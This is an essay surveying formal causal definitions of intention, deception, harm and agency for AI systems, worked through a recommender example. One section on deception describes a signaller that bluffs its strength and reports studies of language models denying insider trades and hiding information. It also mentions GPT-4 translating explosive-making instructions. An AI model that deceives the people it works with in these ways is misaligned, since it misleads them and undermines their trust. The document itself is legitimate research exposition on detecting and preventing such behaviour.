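*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing it under some other action would make that action just as good for the agent.

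In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to Bob, the garage 60 and Alice's car nothing. The fire then leaves him 40 better off than doing nothing. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100 and he wouldn't set the fire, so he intends to get the payout. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and he would still set the fire. Bob therefore knowingly causes the loss of the car but doesn't intend it. If he wanted the car destroyed and didn't care about the payout, he would intend the loss of the car and not the payout, although the fire would have the same effects.

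The formal version compares the agent's policy π with a set of reference policies that it could have followed instead. The agent intentionally causes the outcome of a variable X if there is a reference policy π̂, and a set of variables Y that includes X, such that

𝔼_π[U] ≤ 𝔼_π̂[U_{Y_π}],

and no smaller set would do. On the right-hand side, the agent follows π̂, but the variables in Y take the values they would have had under π. Y can contain several variables because an agent may have several reasons for acting. For example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction, and no single benefit would be enough to persuade her. Requiring the smallest set excludes side effects, such as the charity's newsletter.

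The definition counts instrumental goals as intended. If a robot must acquire beans, operate the espresso machine and avoid being switched off in order to fetch coffee, it intends all three steps, because it could skip any step that was guaranteed to happen anyway.

Most of this comes from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which defines intention relative to an "epistemic state" consisting of a utility function and the agent's probabilities over causal models. The definition first identifies the variables that the agent intends to affect, using much the same comparison. The agent then counts as intending the best values of those variables that it considers possible.

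Ward and colleagues object to the second step. Suppose a recommender earns utility from watch time, and it earns the most when users fall asleep with the app running. By the 2018 definition, the recommender intends users to watch in their sleep, which it can't influence, and doesn't intend the ordinary watching that its choices cause. The newer definition treats outcomes as guaranteed only in particular settings of the noise, and these must be the smallest set of settings that works. An agent can then intend only outcomes that its decision causes according to its own model of the world.

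The agent's own model matters because people can be mistaken about what they are doing. In a well-known philosophical case, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis didn't intend this death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. We would need to know a trained network's beliefs as well as its utility to apply the definition to it.

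Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome of X only if the graph has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node (Theorem 10). Conversely, for any graph with such a path, there are some functions and some policy for which the agent intends an outcome of X (Theorem 11). This is the same graphical test as for instrumental control incentives, so it too requires a utility node.

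### Does the recommender intend to polarise people?

With clicks as the utility, the trained policy D = S scores 0.65 and the reference policy, "always neutral", scores 0.30. If interested users would be polarised whatever they saw, "always neutral" would score 0.45, still less than 0.65. The recommender therefore causes their polarisation without intending it, even though opinion has an instrumental control incentive.

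The answer changes if we redraw the graph. So far, clicks have depended directly on the interest and the post, and the match M has been only a by-product. Suppose instead that the match affects clicks directly, so that C = 0.1 + 0.4·M + 0.3·O. This leaves every click rate unchanged, but we can now guarantee a match separately from guaranteeing a political post.

| Guaranteed for interested users | Click rate of "always neutral" |
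|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 |
| Polarisation | 0.45 |
| A match | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.65 |

The reference policy does as well as the trained one only if both outcomes are guaranteed, so the recommender intends both, just as Alice intends all three benefits of her donation. If matches are the utility instead, the recommender doesn't intend the polarisation in either graph, because no path leads from O to M. The policy D = S is optimal for both utilities, so the SCM alone isn't enough to determine what the recommender intends, just as it wasn't enough to answer the question of control.

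Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found a similar dependence on the choice of variables. In one version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one man stops it from killing five people. The person who diverts it intends only the hit if the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, but intends the death as well if one variable stands for both.

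Which outcomes an agent intends also depends on the reference policies. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results relative to not working, but intends only to impress his girlfriend relative to taking a different job that pays the same and would please his parents.

### Deception

A standard view in philosophy is that deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief. As *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out, this excludes misleading someone by accident. Ward and three co-authors gave a causal version in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), which Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate. A signaller deceives a target about a claim if

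- the signaller intentionally causes the target's decision,
- the target believes the claim and the claim is false, and
- the signaller doesn't believe the claim.

Here, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim was false.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It defends or retreats, and the target sees only this choice before deciding whether to attack. The target wants to attack only a weak opponent. The signaller gets 2 for not being attacked and 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

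Always defending earns the signaller 2.9 on average, because the target then never attacks. An honest policy, which retreats when weak, earns 2.8. If the target were certain not to attack, the honest policy would earn 3. The signaller therefore intends to prevent an attack, and when it is weak, it deceives the target about its strength.

Now suppose that the signaller's utility is 1 for defending and 0 for retreating, as if it had orders to hold its position. Always defending is still its best policy, and the target still mistakes a weak signaller for a strong one. But retreating is now worse than defending even if the target is guaranteed not to attack, so the signaller doesn't intend to prevent an attack and, by the 2023 definition, isn't deceiving the target.

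An analyst who knows nothing about the signaller's utility can still measure the target's mistake. Switching from the honest policy to always defending raises the share of games in which the target wrongly treats the signaller as strong from 0 to 0.1. The analyst can also check the third clause, because the signaller observes its own strength and its policy is known. The signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so it doesn't meet the definition of believing that it is strong.

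The target's belief is harder to establish. The definition depends on what the target would do if it could observe the signaller's strength, but the target's policy has no such input. In the game, we can work this out from the target's utility, because the target would want to attack a weak opponent. Without the system's utility, we can therefore measure the effect on the target only if we have another way to find out what the target believes. If the targets are human, researchers can ask them and include their answers in the model as an ordinary variable.

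Sahbane and colleagues also compared two ways of preventing deception: a path-specific objective that excluded the signal's effect on the target's decision, and a shield that rejected any policy that failed a deception check. Both produced the best honest policy in the war game. In a second game, the signaller could earn utility only by influencing the target, so the path-specific agent learned nothing, while the shielded agent again found the best honest policy. Using the shield requires knowing the signaller's utility, because the deception check includes the intention clause.

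A definition of deception that leaves out intention may still need a utility. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) adopts a "functional" definition of this kind, but it requires the receiver's false belief to lead to actions that benefit the AI system, so anyone applying it has to specify what counts as a benefit.

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) shows that a system's outputs can look deceptive even when nothing in the system favours concealment. One example is a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to say it will trade on inside information, and another to decide whether to say it will admit this. It announces a trade and a cover-up a quarter of the time. To test whether a language model's falsehoods depend on their benefits, Shkolnikov proposes comparing denials of trades that happened, which protect the gains, with confessions to trades that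 didn't happen, which achieve nothing. If a model prefers only the first kind of falsehood, that is some evidence that the benefit matters.

An experimenter can make this comparison on a fixed model, using the scores it gives to possible answers. The experimenter assumes that keeping the gains is a benefit and tests whether the model's answers depend on it. A positive result doesn't show that the model has an objective of its own, because the prompt may have told it to act as a profit-seeking trader. In experiments on two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov found deceptive-looking behaviour without the proposed mechanism, but also found that changing what the recipient knew could change a model's preference for misleading them.

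### Harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action ā. If the action a led to the outcome y in circumstances x, the harm is

h = 𝔼[max{0, U(ā, x, Y_ā) − U(a, x, y)} | a, x, y].

In the paper, U is the utility of the person affected, called the user. The paper explicitly allows the agent to pursue any objective and to be unaware of the user's preferences.

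Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, for an overall survival rate of 80%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are equal, but only treatment 2 kills patients who would have lived without it. They make up 10% of all patients, so its expected harm is 0.1 if survival has a utility of 1. Calculating harm requires an SCM because it compares two outcomes for the same patient, but it doesn't require knowing the doctor's motives.

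Suppose the trained recommender's users want to avoid polarisation, so their utility is 1 − O. If the default is a neutral post, each interested user suffers a harm of 1 and uninterested users suffer none, for an average of 0.5. If the default is a political post, the average harm is 0 and the average benefit is 0.5. If users care only about seeing posts that match their interests, the harm is 0 with either default. These figures are the same whether the platform trained the recommender on clicks or on matches.

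Richens and colleagues also propose subtracting a multiple of the expected harm from an agent's objective. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, this could reduce expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the treatment effect. Choosing a dose this way requires an open decision and an objective to maximise, but measuring the harm of a given dose doesn't.

Other researchers dispute the formula. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a default level of utility as well as a utility function on outcomes. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe three tuberculosis treatments for which pairwise comparisons are circular: B is less harmful than A, and C is less harmful than B, but C is more harmful than A. They prefer a definition based on expected utility, which always gives a consistent ranking. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the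 counterfactual approach and extends it to several actions ranked by their average results. It counts someone as harmed if their outcome is worse than it would have been under an action with a worse average result. All of these definitions require some way to judge which outcomes are better for people, but none requires knowledge of what the system is trying to achieve.

### Explaining a system and judging it

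These definitions therefore use utilities in two ways. An *attributed utility* is a claim about the system that can be false. Saying that the recommender maximises clicks implies something about why it has its policy and how that policy would change in other circumstances. An *evaluative standard* specifies which effects are good or bad. People can argue about whether it is the right standard, but facts about the recommender's objective can't refute it.

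| Question about a system | Utility required |
|---|---|
| Did its output cause a false belief? | None for the system |
| Did it intend an outcome? | The system's |
| Did it deceive someone, by the 2023 definition? | The system's |
| Did it deceive someone, by the 2025 functional definition? | A benefit to the system |
| Did it harm someone? | The affected person's, or one chosen by an evaluator |

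The formula 1 − O can serve as a measure of harm or as the recommender's objective, but using it to measure harm doesn't imply that the recommender is trying to prevent polarisation. A large harm also doesn't show that the recommender intended it. A regulator could therefore enforce a limit on harm using only the policy, a causal model of users and an agreed standard, but a ban on intentional deception would require evidence about the system's objective.

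### Reading intention from behaviour

We often work out what people intend by watching them, without first being told their utility. Ward and colleagues offer a second definition for this purpose, behavioural intention, which needs no utility node. It uses a *policy oracle*, which, like an "agent" in Friedl and colleagues' sense, supplies a policy for every possible intervention on the environment. A system behaviourally intends an outcome if that outcome belongs to a smallest possible set of outcomes that, when guaranteed, makes the system change its policy.

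This definition can distinguish the two recommenders in the redrawn graph. Suppose interested users are guaranteed a match whatever they see, and the platform retrains its recommender. One trained on clicks would still show them political posts, because polarisation adds 0.3. For one trained on matches, political posts would have no advantage, so it would return to neutral posts if those were its baseline. The trained policy on its own stays the same whatever we guarantee, so by this definition it intends nothing.

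The objection is therefore right only if "behaviour" includes how the system would adapt. Even then, interpreting the result requires assumptions about utility. Ward and colleagues prove that behavioural intention matches their original definition if the system is optimal for some utility under every intervention and departs from its baseline only for a strict gain (Theorem 14). They acknowledge that without such assumptions, anything that adapts may count as having intentions under the behavioural definition.

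Ward and colleagues apply a test of intention to two agents in CoinRun, a video game where the player must reach a coin. Other researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and another on levels where its position varied. When the coin was placed directly in front of the first agent, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The second agent took the coin and no longer headed for the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that only the second agent intended to get the coin. They didn't check every possible set of outcomes, so for the first agent the test shows only that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason by itself.

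*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) suggests that an agent rewarded for an outcome could be said to desire it. The first CoinRun agent is a counterexample, since its training rewarded it for coins.

Ward and colleagues tested for intention in language models by changing the prompt. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help. In another test, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". GPT-4 stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead. When they added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say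 "monkey", as an instrumental goal.

The same method produced an awkward result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. GPT-4 complied, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that naming it may have changed the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the related problem that a changed prompt may alter a model's beliefs or merely lead it to play a role.

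*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extended the method from individual demonstrations to multiple-choice tests, with questions written by GPT-4. A model scored a point for helpful intent if it chose a helpful answer and then switched to a different helpful answer when told that the result of the first had already happened. In each family of models, the smallest scored lowest, while GPT-4, Claude Opus and Sonnet, and the largest Llama and Mistral models scored nearly perfectly.

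A separate test looked for unethical actions taken as a means to a goal. Many models scored around 0.25, the level expected from random answers. Llama-13b-chat scored furthest below this because it usually chose the unethical action even when the action was no longer needed, so its behaviour didn't show the change used to identify intent. A model can therefore get a low score for harmful intent by being consistently harmful. The researchers supplied the evaluative standards "helpful" and "unethical".

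All of these prompt tests can be run on a model with fixed weights, because they measure its responses to inputs. Telling GPT-4 that an ambulance is coming changes only its input. To interpret the new answer as evidence of intent, Ward and colleagues assume that GPT-4 approximately maximises some utility in a wide range of situations, but they say it is unclear how far this is true of language models.

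Knowing the utility would not be enough either. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an AI maximises a known utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its training environment. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and a second drug then holds every patient's blood pressure at a particular level. Two internal models fit all the training data equally well. According to one, the treatments now succeed 20% and 80% of the time, so the AI would choose the second treatment. According to the other, they succeed 80% and 40% of the time, so it would choose the first. We therefore can't tell from its past behaviour which treatment it will choose.

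Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone can't reveal how harmful an AI believes its decisions are. An evaluator with a correct causal model and the patient's utility could still calculate how harmful those decisions actually are.

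## The frozen policy and the process that trained it

Training on clicks and training on matches can both produce the policy D = S, and a causal model of the finished recommender doesn't show which one the platform used. But training is a causal process too, and a larger model can include it. Perhaps the utility is missing only because the modeller left training out of the model.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test based on this idea. A system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that wants to maximise profit would change its prices if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to block a pipe may be the perfect size for reducing the flow of water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

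In a CID, the modeller marks the decisions and utilities in advance. Kenton and colleagues instead work them out from experiments.

### Mechanism variables

In a mechanised SCM, each ordinary variable V has a mechanism variable Ṽ, which specifies how V depends on its parents. The mechanism variable for a decision, D̃, is the policy, and for a coin toss it would be the coin's bias.

An intervention on V changes its value but not its mechanism. An intervention on Ṽ changes the mechanism, which is the rule that determines V, and the experimenter must make the change in a way the agent can learn about. If the agent faces the same problem many times, an intervention on V changes a single round, after the agent has finished learning, while an intervention on Ṽ changes every round.

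Arrows can also connect mechanisms. An arrow from X̃ to D̃ means that changing how X works changes the policy, even when all other mechanisms stay the same. Causal modellers often assume there are no such arrows. For example, the physical law relating altitude to temperature is the same in every country. Kenton and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when one of the mechanisms is an agent's policy.

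Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), but the ground is icy, so its final position (X) matches its choice with probability 0.75 and is the opposite square otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, so it learns to go right. If the cheese probabilities are then swapped, going right succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, and going left succeeds with probability 0.70. A mouse that can learn from the new arrangement goes left, but a frozen copy of the old policy still goes right.

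The retrained mouse changes direction, which shows that there is an arrow from Ũ to D̃. There is also an arrow from X̃ to D̃, because the mouse would learn to go left if the ice reversed 75% of its moves. For the frozen policy, no arrows lead into D̃.

### Recovering the labels

The mouse adapts to changes in both the ice and the cheese, but its position matters only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues separate means from ends by cutting variables off from their effects. They call an arrow from W̃ to Ṽ *terminal* if

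- Ṽ can still respond to W̃ when the variables that W directly affects no longer depend on W, and
- Ṽ doesn't respond to W̃ when the variables that V directly affects no longer depend on V.

If the mouse's chance of getting cheese no longer depended on where it ends up, the mouse would have no reason to adapt to the ice, so the arrow from X̃ to D̃ isn't terminal. The arrow from Ũ to D̃ meets the first condition because U has no effects to cut. It meets the second because, if the mouse's choice had no influence on its position, the mouse would have no reason to change its policy when the cheese moved.

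These arrows determine the labels. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leads out of its mechanism. All other variables are chance nodes.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the right labels under five assumptions (Theorem 1). Roughly, these are:

1. Every agent has a utility that its decisions can affect, and different agents don't share a utility.
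2. Agents respond optimally to every combination of changes to the mechanisms.
3. If several policies are equally good, an agent always picks the first in some fixed order.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
5. The experimenter can replace any variable's mechanism with any deterministic function of its parents.

The second assumption is that agents maximise a utility, so the theorem can identify which variable they maximise but can't establish that a system maximises one. When the first assumption fails, the procedure can give wrong results, such as identifying a human and a robot that share a utility as a single agent.

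Real training often violates the second and third assumptions too. Two runs with different random seeds may produce different policies in the same environment, so an experimenter would need to repeat the training without any intervention as a control. Training may also stop short of the optimum. Suppose a platform trains on clicks but gets "always political", which is slightly worse than D = S. If polarisation then becomes more valuable, retraining may give "always political" again, and the experiment would fail to detect the click objective.

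### Why the frozen policy has no utility node

A thermostat keeps its old rule when it is rewired, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

They take the same view of reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent because training in a different environment would produce a different policy. The learned policy usually isn't an agent, because it stays the same when the effects of its actions change. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

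If we apply the procedure to the frozen policy D = S, it finds no arrows into D̃ and labels every variable as a chance node. The result is an ordinary causal network, which we have been calling a bare mechanism. By this test, leaving out the utility node is the correct way to model the frozen recommender, but the resulting model does not include the training process.

### Telling clicks from matches

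If polarisation raises the click rate by 0.5 instead of 0.3, "always political" averages 0.80 clicks and D = S averages 0.75. A recommender retrained to maximise clicks would therefore switch to "always political", while one retrained to maximise matches would keep D = S.

The best policy for clicks changes only when polarisation adds more than 0.4, so raising its effect from 0.3 to 0.39 wouldn't be enough to distinguish the two objectives.

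| Change to the environment | Retrained on clicks | Retrained on matches | Not retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarisation adds 0.5 to the click rate | Always political | D = S | D = S |
| Users click more on posts that don't match their interest | D = 1 − S | D = S | D = S |
| The software records a match when the post doesn't match | D = S | D = 1 − S | D = S |
| Posts no longer affect opinions | D = S | D = S | D = S |

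The second and third rows show terminal arrows from C̃ and M̃ to the policy, so the procedure labels C as the utility in one case and M in the other. The procedure also shows whether opinion is a means to an end. Suppose polarisation adds 0.5 and posts then stop affecting opinions. A recommender retrained on clicks would go back from "always political" to D = S, so it responds to the mechanism for opinion. This response would disappear if clicks no longer depended on opinion, so opinion is only a means. A recommender trained on matches wouldn't respond to the mechanism for opinion.

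Retraining can also measure how much weight a recommender's objective gives to opinion. The earlier objectives of the form M + k·O all lead to D = S when k is between −1 and 1. To measure k, an experimenter can make the software record each match with only probability m, and retrain the recommender with lower and lower values of m.

- For an uninterested user, a neutral post is worth m on average and a political post is worth k. If k = 0.75, the recommender starts showing these users political posts when m falls below 0.75.
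- For an interested user, a political post is worth m + k and a neutral post is worth 0. If k = −0.5, the recommender starts showing these users neutral posts when m falls below 0.5.
- If k = 0, the policy doesn't change as long as m is above 0.

Kenton and colleagues use mechanism variables to question the earlier remedy of rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks. If the platform fits its click predictor to past user data, a change in how users react to posts changes the data, then the predictor, and then the policy. In our example, a predictor fitted to new data could learn that political posts now add 0.5, and the retrained recommender would switch to "always political".

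The causal influence diagram for this remedy doesn't show this route, because the route runs through the mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues note that the remedy's designers probably had a different kind of predictor in mind, like those used for path-specific objectives. They conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only if no arrows lead into the mechanisms of non-decision variables.

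### An actor and its critic

Treating just one part of a system as a bare mechanism can also be misleading. Many reinforcement learning systems have a *critic*, which estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an *actor*, which chooses actions that the critic rates highly. In a simple one-step version, the actor's action A affects the state S, which determines the reward R. The critic outputs a list of estimates, Q. Its objective is −(R − Q(A))², so it does best when its estimate for the chosen action is correct. The actor's objective is Q(A), the critic's estimate for that action.

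We might treat the actor as machinery that follows advice, and draw a diagram in which only the critic has a decision and a utility. In that diagram, neither the state S nor the reward R lies on a path from the critic's estimates to its utility, so by the graphical test, there is no instrumental control incentive on either. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised this example in 2019 as a reason to doubt incentive analysis, since the system as a whole is trying to influence both.

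The diagram is wrong because the critic influences the actor through training. If actions start to affect the state differently, the critic learns new estimates, and the actor learns a new policy from them. The actor therefore passes the adaptation test and should have its own decision and utility nodes. The earlier recommender model had no utility node and left the question of incentives open, whereas this diagram leads to a wrong conclusion about them.

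The correct diagram has two agents, so the definitions for a single agent do not apply. Kenton and colleagues say a new definition would have to capture the joint influence of the actor and the critic. They also offer a simpler diagram that represents the whole system as one agent, which chooses A to increase R. In this diagram, the state and the reward have instrumental control incentives.

### Language models that adapt within a prompt

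A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but its input can include a record of the session so far. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier work on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. A network with frozen weights got better at these problems as its record grew, even though the best options were the opposite of those in its training.

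In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) showed language models one of four nonsense words on each trial. The model answered "left" or "right", earning $5 or $25 for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. From time to time, the correct answers for all four words switched without warning. A model that understood this could use one mistake to correct its answers for the other three words.

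In some sessions, the models' accuracy fell to nearly 0% on the first trial after a reversal and then rose to about 80% on the next. Humans recovered to over 90%. Zeng and Wang selected these sessions because accuracy on that second trial was above chance, so 80% isn't the models' overall recovery rate. Such sessions were less common among language models than among humans, and more common among larger open-weight models than smaller ones. In the other sessions, the models recovered slowly.

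The results were also mixed in a more practical test. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave language models three groups of tools that could all do the same scheduling tasks. Only one group was reliable at a time, and the reliable group sometimes changed during a 90-turn session. The accuracy score was the product of the shares of calls that went to the reliable group after each change. Ye then added a prompt telling the models to reuse the last tool that had worked and to switch groups after a failure.

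| Model | Accuracy with the usual prompt | Accuracy with the added instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

GPT-5.5 did better with the usual prompt than its low score suggests. When a new group became reliable for the first time, it still completed 87% of the tasks, because it called the reliable tools along with unreliable ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to commit to one group early. Its accuracy was about 0.40 lower after the reliable group changed than in matched sessions where the same group stayed reliable.

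Other models have adapted poorly. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a model meant to simulate participants in psychology experiments, on a task where the better of two options switched after 50 trials. Centaur's training data included a similar task, but in some runs the model showed no sign of adapting.

Training can also affect how readily a model switches actions after failures. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained small language models on games played by an ideal Bayesian player. Before reinforcement learning, the models switched after failures about as often as that player did. Whether reinforcement learning then made them switch less readily depended on how often the right action had succeeded beforehand and how much the models experienced its success during training.

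A frozen network can adapt when the effects of its actions change, but we can't assume that it will. Kenton and colleagues' claim that learned policies *in general* won't adapt remains reasonable for a policy like D = S, which has no input that could reveal a change. The claim is less reliable for language models with long records of their own actions and results.

These experiments also don't show what the models are adapting for. In Ye's test, GPT-5.5 may have changed its behaviour because the prompt included instructions for doing so. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) suggests that a model given a raw record of past attempts and rewards behaves more as if it were imitating examples than learning by reinforcement. To find a utility node, researchers would have to run the terminal-arrow test within the prompt, for example by telling the model that a tool's success no longer affects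 whether the task gets done.

### Which variables count as mechanisms

Whether an adapting language model passes Kenton and colleagues' test depends on how we model it. If we treat the whole record of the session as its input, its policy is a single fixed function from records to actions, so the model responds to its inputs but doesn't adapt its policy. If we instead define the policy as the rule the model follows at a given point in the session, earlier results can change that rule, and the model can pass the test.

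Kenton and colleagues take the second approach with a bandit algorithm. The algorithm's choice in the second round depends on its choice and reward in the first. They leave the first round out of the graph, which turns this dependence into an arrow from the reward mechanism to the policy. The procedure then labels the choice a decision and the reward a utility, even though the algorithm's code is fixed. By the same reasoning, a language model with frozen weights can be an agent.

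The answer can also depend on which components we include. *OLIVIA* (2026) combines a language model with frozen weights and a small decision layer that learns from feedback during use, so the complete system adapts even though the language model does not.

Leaving out variables can also change which of the remaining ones are labelled as decisions or utilities. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct. If the model includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and the correctness of the readings is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the blueprint is left out, or the utility if the correctness of the readings is left out.

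Similarly, suppose the platform trains its recommender on clicks because clicks bring in advertising revenue. If we model only D = S, there is no utility. If we model the training process, clicks are the utility. If we also include the company's choice of training objective, revenue is the utility and clicks are a means, because the company would choose a different objective if advertisers stopped paying for clicks.

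This doesn't make the labels arbitrary, because once we have chosen the variables and specified how to intervene on them, experiments determine how the policy responds. But we can't say whether a system has a utility until we specify which system we mean and what changes it could adapt to.

### Does retraining tell us about the deployed policy?

Retraining produces a *new* policy, so it doesn't directly test the one already in use. If a recommender switches to "always political" when the platform retrains it, the switch is evidence that the training process favours clicks. That helps explain why the platform ended up with D = S, and helps predict what future versions will do. If the platform retrains its recommender every night, these predictions may matter more to users than the behaviour of any single version.

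But the deployed policy may not have the same objective as its training process. In the CoinRun experiments discussed earlier, varying the coin's position during training produced an agent that went for the coin. A retraining experiment would therefore show that the coin was the training process's goal, even though the first agent ignored it.

To learn about the deployed policy itself, we would have to change its environment without retraining it. If the policy cannot detect the change, this shows only how a fixed rule performs under new conditions. If it can, we can observe how it adapts and compare this with the results of retraining.

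Retraining is also practical only when we have access to the original training process and the resources to run it repeatedly. Kenton and colleagues expect their method to be most useful where experiments require few resources, such as in software simulations.

### What adapting agents must know

If an agent adapts well to many changes, its policies can also reveal what it has learned about the world. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider agents that are told how their environment has changed and respond without retraining. The policy is a fixed function, but it takes the change σ as an additional input:

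π(d | pa_D, σ).

Regret, δ, measures the agent's performance as the difference between the expected utility of the best policy and that of the agent's policy. The possible changes include setting a variable to a fixed value, swapping its values, and hiding some of the agent's inputs. An experimenter can also combine changes by making each one with a certain probability.

If the agent is always optimal, its policies almost always determine the causal graph and joint distribution of all the variables that affect its utility (Theorem 1). If its regret is at most some small δ, they determine an approximate causal model, with an error that grows roughly in proportion to δ (Theorem 2). Richens and Everitt conclude that any agent that adapts this well must have learned a causal model of its environment.

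The proof uses the points where the agent changes its decision. At such a point, two actions have equal expected utility, which gives an equation that can be solved for an unknown probability. We measured the weight k in a similar way, except that there we knew the probabilities and solved for the utility.

Suppose a recommender can't see users' interests, and we want to work out its estimate of the share of users who are interested in politics. We replace some users with uninterested ones, tell it how many, and find that it switches from political to neutral posts once we have replaced 37.5% of them.

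- If its utility is matches, it should switch when half of its users are interested. Since 62.5% of the original users remain, 80% of them must have been interested (0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5).
- If its utility is clicks, a political post is worth 0.4 plus 0.4 times the share of interested users, and a neutral post is worth 0.5 minus 0.4 times that share. It should therefore switch when the share is 12.5%, which means that only 20% of the original users were interested (0.625 × 0.2 = 0.125).

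The same behaviour therefore implies two different beliefs about users, depending on the utility. Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes that we know the utility, because we can't calculate regret or solve these equations without it.

The theorem also requires the best policy to depend on the environment. This rules out a recommender that sees users' interests and maximises matches, because D = S is then optimal for any group of users. The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the utility through other variables in the environment, which excludes our recommender if the model includes opinion as a separate variable. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, extends it to them.

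Levine describes a further result by Richens, Everitt and David Abel about agents that can achieve many goals, each made up of a sequence of smaller ones. An experimenter can estimate from such an agent's policy how likely its actions are to lead from one state to another, and longer sequences of goals allow more accurate estimates. Here too, the experimenter knows which goal the agent is pursuing. If we know neither the agent's goal nor its model of the world, its behaviour is compatible with many combinations of the two.

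## Utilities assigned to a policy after training

Retraining experiments need the original training process. Someone who has only the finished policy and a causal model of its surroundings can still propose a utility and test how well it predicts the policy's choices. The philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly argued that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do.

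### Scoring a hypothesised utility

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They start from a causal Bayesian network, which has the same kind of graph as an SCM but gives each variable a probability distribution instead of a function and a noise term. None of its variables is labelled as a decision or a utility. The calculation has four steps:

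1. Choose a variable to treat as the decision, D, and attach a hypothetical utility U that depends on some chosen target.
2. Find every level of expected utility that some policy could reach, from the worst to the best.
3. For each level, find the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible in every other respect.
4. Take whichever of these policies best predicts the actual policy's choices, and compare its predictions with those of a policy that picks actions uniformly at random.

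The third step keeps assumptions to a minimum. Each of these policies commits the agent to a certain level of success at U and to nothing else, and the low levels ensure that an incompetent agent can still count as pursuing a goal. For a single decision, the score of a policy π is

MEG_U(π) = max_{π′ ∈ Π_U} 𝔼_π[log π′(D | pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|)],

where Π_U is the set of policies from step 3 and |dom(D)| is the number of available actions. If there are several decisions, their terms are added up inside the expectation. With one decision and an observation s, every policy in Π_U has the form

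π′(d | s) ∝ exp(β · 𝔼[U | d, s]).

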